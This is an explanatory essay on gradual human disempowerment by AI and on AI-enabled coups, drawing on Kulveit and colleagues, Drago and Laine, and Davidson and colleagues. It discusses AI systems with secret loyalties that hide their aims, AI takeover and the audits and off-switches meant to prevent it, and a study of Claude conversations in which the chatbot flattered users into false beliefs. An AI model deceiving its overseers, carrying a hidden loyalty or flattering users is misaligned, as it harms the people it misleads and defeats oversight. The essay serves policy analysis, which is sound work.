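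Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI might take over that other work too. A company that insists on human approval for every decision would then be slower and more expensive than its competitors. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas they have to pay human workers a minimum wage and social security contributions, and people take years to train. People may also stop training for occupations they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary.

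The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on shares or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, and companies stop supplying necessities to customers who have so little money.

Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because the economy would be growing. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete, so workers who judged the danger by their pay would notice it late. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They also want to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the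 systems spend without supervision.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas, habits and values that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and currencies do, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Both kinds have always needed human carriers, which has limited the harm, because a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what circulates, an ideology could keep spreading even if its human followers suffered.

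Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and much of the spread came from people who found Sydney interesting, so this is only slight evidence for a culture that machines sustain by themselves.

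Societies slowly learned to be wary of mass spam and online radicalisation, but AI could also produce new kinds of propaganda and artificial companions faster than people learn to resist them. A culture can flourish while losing influence. Many Indigenous peoples in North America have more ways than ever to make and share their art, yet they remain marginal in the states where they live. The paper suggests tracking the share of popular content made by AI, the number and depth of people's relationships with AI, and the results of tests of how well models can persuade people or invent ideologies as warning signs.

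### A state without taxpayers or recruits

The argument about the state draws on Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist who held that rulers' need for money and soldiers pushed them towards more inclusive institutions. States paid for schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed motivated armies. Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff the secret police.

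Suppose, for illustration, that educating a child costs the government 10 and later brings in 15 in extra taxes. The government gains 5, even if ministers care nothing for children. If AI does most of the work and the extra taxes fall to 3, the government loses 7. Its revenue then comes from AI companies, and it can raise more by building power stations for data centres than by educating people.

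Parents might still vote for schools and protest if ministers ignored them. The government would then have to rely on police and soldiers from the same families. Some might refuse to act, and their commanders might let the government fall. Automated police would not refuse, and automated surveillance could identify the organisers before the first march.

Either change alone would leave citizens some leverage, because a government that still needed them as taxpayers or recruits could not risk ruining or enraging them. If both changes happened, only the habits and scruples of officials would protect the vote.

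Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why governments would automate anyway: governments fear falling behind other states, AI administrators would be cheaper, and AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. The lack of conscientious objection would appeal to rulers but harm everyone who relies on officials to refuse orders. If AI also drafted and interpreted laws, citizens could become unable to understand them without AI help. The warning signs are increasingly complex legislation, more AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and elections or protests that no longer affect policy.

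The extreme result would be a new kind of totalitarian state, possibly without a dictator, that pursues its own survival and treats people as an inconvenience. In Ord's scheme, it would be an undesired dystopia.

People who lose their economic leverage might not lose their rights. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and do not serve in armies, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. The comparison may not hold, since pensioners live among workers on whom the state still depends. No democracy has existed in which hardly anyone's work mattered, so experience cannot settle the question. The closest cases are countries that depend on oil revenue.

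### The intelligence curse

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" if it gets most of its income from a resource instead of from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues mention such states briefly, whereas *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), bases its whole argument on them. Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organisation's hold on power. Countries rich in oil or minerals often neglect their citizens because their income comes from those resources instead, a problem that economists call the resource curse.

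The intelligence curse is the same incentive with AI as the resource. Drago and Laine expect it to be stronger, because oil runs out and people still have to extract it, while AI will keep improving and need fewer people. They expect large companies first to stop hiring junior staff and then to cut jobs layer by layer, up to senior management. They also dispute the common claim that some jobs are safe because customers want a human, arguing that even if parents always prefer human teachers, this gives the state no incentive to fund schools.

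They acknowledge that their evidence from oil states is mixed. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 a head from natural resources, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison, think that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and treats its people very well, but it was a stable democracy with an honest bureaucracy before it found oil.

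So a state's source of income does not by itself determine how it treats people. Eibl and Hertog argue that Omanis benefited because their ruler feared revolt. Automated police could remove that fear. Norway's institutions were older than its oil money. These cases support the argument about the state when the loss of tax revenue from citizens coincides with automated force, and they give established democracies more hope than the word "curse" suggests. But Drago and Laine call Norway's path narrow and note that global freedom had declined for 19 years in a row by 2024.

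Drago and Laine also suggest watching how much of a state's revenue comes from AI companies. If that share rose towards what oil and minerals supply in resource-rich states, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold. Oil and minerals supply about 30 per cent of revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average state's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Norway's figure shows a weakness of the test, which measures a government's incentive but not whether the government has acted on it.

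The two works disagree most about who ends up with power. Drago and Laine expect people at the top of states and companies to keep control, at least for a while, as everyone else loses the means to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues think owners and ministers might lose control too, because AI systems would act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

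### How failure spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture and the state might not correct an economy that stopped serving people, because the connections among the three can spread harm as easily as they prevent it. For example, tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

Fixing a problem in one system can also worsen problems in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, the payments would prevent poverty, but citizens would come to depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. A government with the power to protect people from AI propaganda would also decide what they may say and hear. If voters gained more direct control over the government, propaganda that swayed them would become more dangerous.

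This is a strong objection to easy solutions, but it does not show that redistribution must fail. According to Drago and Laine, Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, and Norwegians are still in charge of their government. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their country is only a partial test of whether citizens can keep control of a state that no longer needs their work or taxes.

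Finally, similar incentives operate in all three systems at once. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete for an advantage over one another, and some people campaign for relationships with AI to be socially accepted. The scenario therefore needs no coup, conspiracy or rebellious machine. People could lose control of all three systems even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) mainly blames institutions that attend to conspicuous problems and neglect more important ones. It argues that when AI systems allocate resources in this way, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so institutions cut it out.

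### Earlier versions of the idea

Kulveit and colleagues make clear that many of these ideas predate 2025. They cite Bostrom's "whimper" of 2002 and his later image of a "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after it has lost all consciousness. In 2018, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered whether AI workers might multiply until people could no longer afford necessities. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, wrote in 2019 of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machines get better at pursuing whatever we can measure. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer have a reason to protect people. The 2025 paper adds an account of how failures in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

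In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is 160 times Clare's estimate for permanent totalitarianism, although Critch's concerns extinction. Kulveit and his co-authors call the risk substantial but give no figure.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh published the closest parallel in 2024. She contrasts "decisive" risks, in which AI causes one sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička 2026) lists the harms that build up in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe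 requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. In their milder scenario, the economy booms and crime falls, so people would have much less warning.

### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. The paper describes such limits mostly as stopgaps. People have more to gain from evading a rule when it sacrifices more value, and countries that adopt limits may lose ground to those that don't. The limits would therefore need international coordination, which raises the same enforcement problem as Bostrom's singleton.

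Other proposals aim to give people more influence through faster and more representative democratic procedures, rules that keep AI's work understandable, better forecasting, and AI "delegates" that would represent each person's interests. These might help people keep up, but delegates would face the same competition as companies' AI, because people who let their delegates decide everything could outdo those who stopped to check the decisions.

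Drago and Laine place more hope in choosing which technologies to build. They want defences against AI disasters, partly so that governments have less reason to centralise control. They also want tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them, and eventually AI that answers to each individual user. Their precedent is the change from bronze, which was scarce and armed a small elite in chariots, to iron, which could arm a large part of the population. Economic inequality fell after the change. However, nobody chose iron for these effects, and a company that can save money by replacing its staff has little incentive to buy tools that make them more useful.

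Most of these measures would spread authority, so they count against the complicity claim. Judging whether they work would require a measure of how much power people have lost. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military systems, and that people could lose control too subtly for anyone to notice until it was gone.

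### Would a well-aligned AI warn its users?

One objection to the gradual disempowerment scenario is that if AI systems truly served their users, people could ask them whether humanity was losing control. A capable and honest AI system should spot a slow trend better than a busy person can. The objection is serious because the scenario seems to require both that AI systems are clever enough to run society and that people don't learn from them what is happening.

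But knowing about a danger doesn't remove the incentives behind it. Suppose a manager's AI tells her that replacing her staff will leave people powerless if every company does the same. She still loses business if she alone holds back. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that people who resist such pressure will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that AI might also help rivals reach and enforce an agreement. Drago and Laine would welcome that but expect AI to replace workers before it transforms coordination. Honest AI would therefore make a good outcome more likely but wouldn't guarantee it.

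*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped to reach it disempowered the bystander in up to 96 per cent of the generated settings. An assistant that tried to maximise the user's own power to act did so in as few as 27 per cent. The settings are small artificial worlds, so the percentages don't apply to real societies. But the simulations show that an assistant that loyally serves one person can reduce another person's control, even when no one intends harm.

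Relying on an adviser may have a cost even when its advice is good. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formal measure, which in simplified form is:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what the person can now expect to achieve

Both quantities are based on the person's original goals. Someone who could have achieved 10 alone and can now expect 7 has a score of 3. Under the model's assumptions, a person who ignores the messages can achieve less and less as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals never change. Benevolent advice lowers the score, so a good adviser could leave someone both better off and more dependent.

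### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether chatbots correct their users. It analyses 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

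Sharma and his co-authors call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions conflict with their values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe, so that researchers did not have to read private messages. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the main ratings measure the potential for harm. The stronger model also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

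| Form | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's belief in a plot against them | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide who is right or wrong | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The AI scripts a break-up message and the user sends it | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

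The last column includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. Severe distortion of beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The authors estimate that this would amount to 76,000 conversations a day out of 100 million. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

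The AI most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with them, which they seemed to like. It rarely invented things outright. Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of approving ratings than average. So did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, since people can't mark down an error they still believe. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the AI's words, often with regret.

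A company that trained its chatbot to maximise approval might train it to stop disagreeing, which would weaken the hope that AI will warn people. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with 360 artificial prompts and a preference model, a program that scores answers during training. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. It is unclear whether the increase came from changes in the models, in who left ratings, or in how willing users were to confide.

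The rates are uncertain too. The AI's rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and even a few errors matter when the rates are this low. The study also covers only one chatbot and looks at each conversation separately. It measures what happens to individuals, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns who controls institutions. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the two could connect if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that no longer reflects human values.

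### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that society would slide into powerlessness so quietly. In his view, Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* describe only feedback that makes the danger worse and leave out feedback that might hold it back. He calls their scenarios technologically deterministic because in them AI advances and people merely adapt.

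Jedlička infers from history that people would fight. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, the American screenwriters' union demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than labourers were. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, opposed by a movement of people who have lost work or independence. He also expects Europe, the United States and China to take different paths because their institutions differ.

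People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could likewise cause upheaval before any such system exists, and perhaps prevent one from being built. He calls this a "social singularity". He does not predict that resistance would win, and he allows that a suppressed revolt could strengthen those in power.

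He is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about conflict on the way to disempowerment. But it does discuss regulation, protest and checks between institutions as possible restraints, and argues that each could weaken or backfire. The Luddites are also a discouraging precedent, because the looms stayed in use despite their resistance.

The disagreement depends largely on timing. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need the people who resist, as Hollywood studios needed their writers in 2023. If wages rise before they collapse, many people may not feel threatened until they have lost that leverage. If Jedlička is right about the force of expectations, people may act much earlier.

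### Power as a cause

This literature treats power as a present cause of danger, so it does better than the framing claim suggests. Kulveit and colleagues trace the adoption of AI to competition between companies and between states, and identify who profits from weak regulation. Drago and Laine name OpenAI, which was changing its structure to remove limits on the profits it could keep.

Both works contain much less about why a few companies are able to build such machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly assumes that AI will steadily improve, which is why Jedlička's complaint about determinism resembles the one Cremer and Kemp made in 2021. Jedlička partly fills the gap by tracing the industry's origins to military research, government support and the fortunes of the dot-com boom. Drago and Laine at least treat the direction of technology as a choice.

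Neither work can show that Cremer and Kemp were wrong when they wrote, but some of the predecessors are early enough to be relevant. Christiano's 2019 essay had already compared machine learning to competitive economies in which influence-seeking patterns come to dominate. In 2021, the year Cremer and Kemp posted their paper, Dominic Leggett argued at a conference on AI and ethics that corporations can already be legally obliged to harm people where the law is weak and shareholders would gain.

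## AI-enabled coups, 2025 to 2026

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plan it, but machines that could do the work of soldiers and officials would be very useful to anyone planning to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use such machines to take over a state, and that established democracies would be at risk too. Their report examines how someone might gain such power in the first place, a question mostly left aside in *AGI and lock-in*, which Finnveden co-wrote.

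### Why a coup needs other people

In a military coup, officers replace the government by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the checks on his power one by one until nobody can stop him. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. They tend to happen in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy. Military coups are almost unknown in mature democracies, where Tom Davidson worries more about executive coups. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

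Some coups have needed very few soldiers. Sixty deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains how this is possible, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else is likely to do. Soldiers don't want to fight their comrades, and they want to be on the winning side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses that it is hard for people on the spot to tell whether a coup will succeed, and dangerous for them to choose wrongly.

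A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose an officer prefers the present government. Being on the winning side is worth 2 to her if the government survives and 1 if the plotters win, while being on the losing side costs her 10. If she thinks the plotters will win with probability *p*, then:

value of joining = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 10

value of resisting = (1 − *p*) × 2 − *p* × 10

Joining is better once *p*, the plotters' chance of winning, exceeds 12/23, or about 52 per cent. An officer who dislikes the plotters will therefore join them once they look slightly more likely to win than to lose. If her colleagues reason the same way, their expectation that the plotters will win is self-fulfilling.

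In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Daniel Filan asked how a third of an army could beat the other two-thirds. Davidson answered that it could not if the majority knew they were all on the same side. But if each member of the majority can only guess what the others think, a minority may win by making its victory look complete. Singh found a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to project control and inevitability. This may be partly because plotters who are already strong can more easily look strong. Sutton, reviewing Singh's book for *Australian Outlook*, judged it highly credible scholarship whether or not a reader accepts its coordination theory. Much of the book's detail comes from Ghana, which Anderson (2016) describes as its primary example.

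The theory also helps explain why mature democracies are so safe from military coups. American soldiers expect one another to obey the Constitution, so a general who ordered a coup would expect no one to join him. Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need people to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so much of society refused to cooperate.

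### The machines the argument assumes

Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons research and computer security, and that can also control robots. They did not think the AI of April 2025 could help plotters much, but they thought much more capable systems were plausible within five or ten years.

As part of their case, they cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ computing operations a second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If an AI used computing as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of it. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker, so together they would be equivalent to roughly 5 million to 50 billion people.

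About 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide. One company would have 2,500 times that workforce at the top of the range and a quarter of it at the bottom. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, and they note that far fewer than 20 million people work in any single field, such as weapons. Still, their most dramatic claims, that one project could achieve more in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, depend on where in this range the true figure falls.

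Davidson told Filan about some existing evidence on persuasion, a Reddit experiment in which AI-written comments tailored to their recipients ranked near the top percentile for persuasiveness. He was speaking from memory, and Filan believed the study would never be published. Davidson expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later, because training gives a model quick, clear feedback on mathematics or code but very little on how a political manoeuvre turns out.

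### Loyalty, secrecy and exclusive access

In their 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. The first is "singular loyalty", meaning an AI workforce that obeys one person or a small group. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order they think is wrong, as senior members of Richard Nixon's Justice Department did in 1973 when he told them to fire the prosecutor investigating him. Dafoe warned in 2018 that autonomous weapons could weaken this check. Davidson and colleagues add that a ruler with obedient machines could replace even the allies who had helped him.

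Military AI loyal to a head of state could appear without anyone intending a coup. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and can argue that military AI should obey him as soldiers do. Today's military systems follow their operators' instructions, and the operators are responsible for staying within the law. Without human operators, either the machines must judge whether an order is legal or nobody will. Many people will be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgement, especially in a war. Davidson was not confident that a line-by-line reading of the American Constitution would forbid a robot army loyal to the president, though he thought such an army would clearly go against the Constitution's design.

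The second factor is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for someone else. Such a loyalty would defeat any rule that people could check only by watching how the system normally behaves. It could also spread to later systems, since companies increasingly use AI to develop new AI. Researchers had already trained models that concealed their aims in experiments, but according to the report the deception was basic and easy to discover. Inserting a sophisticated loyalty would have taken a lot of skilled work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Davidson and his co-authors fear that this protection will weaken when AI does most of the work and few people oversee it.

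The third factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Filan raised the objection that if AI helps plotters, it should help their opponents too. This doesn't hold under exclusive access, because the opponents have only weaker AI. Davidson said that under singular loyalty, the opponents might have equally good AI for advice, but it would not control the government's robots or hold any official's legal powers. He thinks exclusive access alone might not be enough for a coup, and that its most obvious use would be to help someone bring about one of the other two factors.

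### Presidents, officers and chief executives

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. They don't say how many of these people would seize power if they could. They think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting only somewhat more power. One possible motive they list is the belief that failing to take control would lead to a global catastrophe. A plotter with that motive could use existential-risk research to justify seizing power, as Caplan had feared in 2008.

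Researchers describe two broad routes to an AI-enabled coup. In one, the plotter gains control of armed machines, either the state's own or new ones. In the other, AI strengthens the older methods used by soldiers and elected strongmen. Many governments have powers they rarely use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader watch far more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents. Drago and Laine argue that a government that could fund itself by taxing AI companies would also have less to lose by angering its citizens.

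A coup by a company would have little precedent. American fruit companies helped to overthrow governments in poorer countries, but Davidson knew of no case in which an arms manufacturer had used its own products to take over its own state. Manufacturers have always needed soldiers to operate their weapons, and armies buy from several manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and an army would depend on a single company if that company's AI designed everything the army used.

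The chief executive of such a company would have the best AI from the start, whereas a president would have to obtain it. But the executive would have to hide what he was doing from employees, auditors and anyone who might examine the system years later, while a president could act in public and claim legitimate authority at every step. Davidson saw arguments on both sides about which coup is more likely. The president's advantage seems larger, because most of what he needs is political and sitting leaders have staged coups before.

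The remedies Davidson and his co-authors propose are designed for democracies, and autocracies are a harder case. He considers China and Russia at very high risk of an AI-enabled coup, since their leaders are already perhaps halfway there, and he admitted that preventing one sometimes seems "a bit hopeless". Democracies could refuse to sell such governments powerful AI, but he thinks this would only help until China could supply it.

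### Which checks the remedies would restore

Most of the proposals replace a check that people now provide simply by being necessary.

| Measure | Who would act | Check it restores |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Developers, in the documents that set out how a model should behave | Officials and soldiers who refuse illegal orders |
| Independent experts audit models, training data and code for hidden loyalties | Developers, with governments requiring it | Colleagues who would notice and report a plot |
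| Security rules and usage logs cover senior executives too | Developers | Limits on what a chief executive can do unobserved |
| No single person can command enough armed machines for a coup | Governments | Commanders who must each agree to take part |
| The armed forces buy AI from several independent projects | Governments | Competition among suppliers |
| Legislators, auditors and others have access to capable AI | Developers and governments | Opponents who can match the leader's advice |
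| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | Governments | A neutral civil service |

Davidson and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. They want each weapon to have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement. Davidson told Filan that two separate companies might provide much of the benefit of having many, because each could check the other's systems. One company's AI might operate a robot while the other's could shut it down.

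If each company's system had an independent 5 per cent chance of a hidden loyalty, there would be only a 0.25 per cent chance that both had one, and even then the two might be loyal to different people. This benefit would disappear if both companies used the same AI to build their systems. The report therefore recommends variety among the AI projects as well as the contractors.

A government might instead gather the most advanced AI work into one national project. Davidson and colleagues would avoid this unless other dangers make it necessary. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed project could be safer than the arrangements of 2025, when few rules restrained companies or presidents, but that several well-regulated companies would probably be safer still. Government oversight carries a similar danger, because a president who said he feared a coup by a company's chief executive could put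 his own supporters in charge of the company and gain the exclusive access that oversight was meant to prevent. The report's recommendation to build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch is therefore one of its most important.

The obvious weakness of all these measures is that a powerful leader might remove them. Davidson and colleagues answer that he could not remove some measures, such as the terms on which a company supplies AI to his government, on his own. They also expect many potential plotters to be opportunists who would act only if an easy chance arose. The second answer is more convincing, because a moderate obstacle can stop an opportunist.

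They also hope that everyone will support limits from "behind the veil of ignorance", meaning before anyone knows who will be in a position to seize power. But presidents and chief executives already know that they are unusually well placed to do so. They might be persuaded by the prospect of their successors inheriting the same AI systems. George Washington gave up power voluntarily after two terms, and most later American presidents kept to that limit before any law required it.

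### How the danger compares with AI takeover

Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second only to AI takeover among the dangers from AI. Because far fewer people work on coups, he thought extra effort there would do more good than extra effort on AI takeover. He ranked coups above terrorism with AI-designed diseases because hardly anyone wants to kill everybody, while very many people want more power and some of them will already control advanced AI.

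When Filan asked for the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said 10 per cent, called the number "very made up", and gave about the same for AI takeover. His explanation would support a higher figure. He supposed that the company route might involve two doubtful steps with a 40 per cent chance each:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

He then noted that the government route should perhaps be added. Two independent routes at 16 per cent each would combine to 29 per cent. By giving a figure of 10 per cent, he probably meant that he takes the two dangers about equally seriously.

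In both an AI takeover and a coup that uses secretly loyal AI, very capable systems gain control of important institutions while appearing to serve them. The hidden goal arises by accident during training in the first case, while someone deliberately puts it there in the second. Audits, secure computers, protection for whistleblowers and close monitoring of how companies use their computing power would therefore help against both.

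Aligning AI would not prevent a coup, because an aligned system might obey a would-be dictator. Davidson resisted the conclusion that alignment research makes coups more likely, since a plotter needs only to believe that his AI systems are loyal, even if they are not. But he accepted that the risk would rise if everyone knew that researchers had solved alignment.

An AI-enabled coup could affect people outside the country where it happened. Davidson expected that if the United States led the world in AI and remained a democracy, its companies would compete for foreign customers and its many political factions would restrain any attempt at world domination. A dictator there could set the companies' prices and might use the country's lead in AI to control the rest of the world. The regime might then last indefinitely, for the reasons given in *AGI and lock-in*. A coup in a weaker country would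 be a disaster for its people but much less likely to decide humanity's future.

### Could a plotter trust the machines?

Filan offered a reason to hope that the leaders of AI companies would not attempt a coup. A company that gave its AI a secret loyalty would have proved that AI can hide its aims. Its leaders should then worry that the AI was deceiving them too, and that a coup would put it in power instead of them. Because the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, even a 5 per cent chance of causing an AI takeover should be enough to deter them.

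Davidson replied that the plotter might have good evidence that his system was safe. An AI trained to pass outsiders' tests may still be unable to fool a better test it has never seen. He expects people to be able to create secret loyalties before AI can deceive its makers unaided, because a large research effort would go into creating them. He also fears that companies will release risky systems anyway, and a chief executive who has already accepted that danger may see little extra risk in a coup.

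He conceded that a plotter would probably have to spread his AI through the armed forces faster than his competitors spread theirs, and that anyone seriously worried about misalignment would hesitate to do that. The objection is therefore strongest for cautious plotters. A reckless or overconfident leader could go ahead, and if he had misjudged his AI systems, the coup might succeed only until they took power themselves.

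### Would an army let it happen?

Armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their weapons. Davidson and colleagues expect them to be careful about automation, but think that competition with other states could weaken this caution. If a rival's weapons were improving every month, the risk of a coup might seem theoretical compared with the risk of defeat. Partial automation could also be enough for a coup, since past coups have succeeded with small forces while everyone else stood by. Davidson told Filan that if a tenth of the machines were loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the loyal tenth could win.

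In the same interview he made a better case than the report does that armies could resist secret control. Real forces would use hundreds of different systems from many suppliers, and a single company might find it very hard to keep hidden control of them all. Military reviewers already look for foreign spies and could find a domestic plot by the same methods. These are good reasons to doubt that a company could carry out a secret coup. The same safeguards would offer little protection against a president who openly demanded obedience, because the reviewers would be checking that the machines obeyed him.

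### Sharing access without arming everyone

Exclusive access is dangerous, but so is giving everyone an AI that can design weapons or break into computers. Davidson and colleagues would ideally give the public access to general reasoning and strategic advice. Where that is too risky, they would still give access to many people within the project, its auditors, and both the executive and the legislature. They want defenders to use powerful hacking abilities to secure important systems before access widens. Weapons research would stay restricted and be supervised by more than one branch of government.

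Such a middle course might work because the danger of misuse keeps growing with each new user, while access for a few dozen people may be enough to stop a plotter from monopolising the system. If one person in 10,000 would use the system for mass murder, to take an invented figure, the chance that at least one user would do so is about 1 per cent with 100 users and 63 per cent with 10,000. The people with access must be independent of one another, though, because even a hundred employees who all report to the same chief executive would not restrain him much.

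### A human ruler or a machine

A harder objection is that a human dictator might be less bad than a misaligned AI. Even a selfish ruler would probably share some of other people's values, whereas a misaligned AI might share none. A coup might even prevent a worse disaster if it ended the race to build more powerful AI.

Suppose AI takeover would destroy all the value of the future and a human dictatorship only a tenth of it. Without a coup, let the chance of AI takeover be 20 per cent, so the expected loss is also 20 per cent. If a coup happens and the later chance of AI takeover is *r*, the expected loss is:

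0.1 + 0.9*r*

This is below 20 per cent only if *r* is below about 11 per cent. Even on assumptions so favourable to the dictator, the coup would have to cut the risk from the AI systems themselves almost in half to do any good. The coup might well increase that risk, because a plotter who cannot rely on human supporters has to give his AI great power with few people watching it. International competition could also continue after he won.

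The favourable assumptions are also doubtful. Davidson and Filan agreed that someone willing to stage a coup is probably more aggressive than most people, and Althaus and Baumann's worst cases were rulers who enjoyed cruelty, a motive an indifferent machine would lack. Davidson told Filan that whether rule by a misaligned AI would be better or worse than rule by the president who had trusted it depends on "various philosophical considerations". Preventing both outcomes is easier to defend than choosing between them, and most of the remedies would help with both.

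### Machines that always obey the law

Filan's last major objection was to the remedy itself. He argued that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law, and that independence would have been impossible if every soldier and official had been a machine trained to uphold it. People under an authoritarian government may have even better reasons to break its laws. The law can also be unclear, and Filan joked that he was only 90 per cent sure that the American Constitution permits an air force.

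Davidson had assumed that a sensible set of rules would let people change them by legal means, but he granted that the rules might fix too much in place. He suggested that an AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. Without the good-faith condition, judges who had joined a coup could order AI to support it. In a true constitutional crisis, he thought, it might be better for AI to weigh everyone's interests than to follow the letter of the law. That would give AI the kind of discretion soldiers now have, but it would also make its behaviour harder to predict or check.

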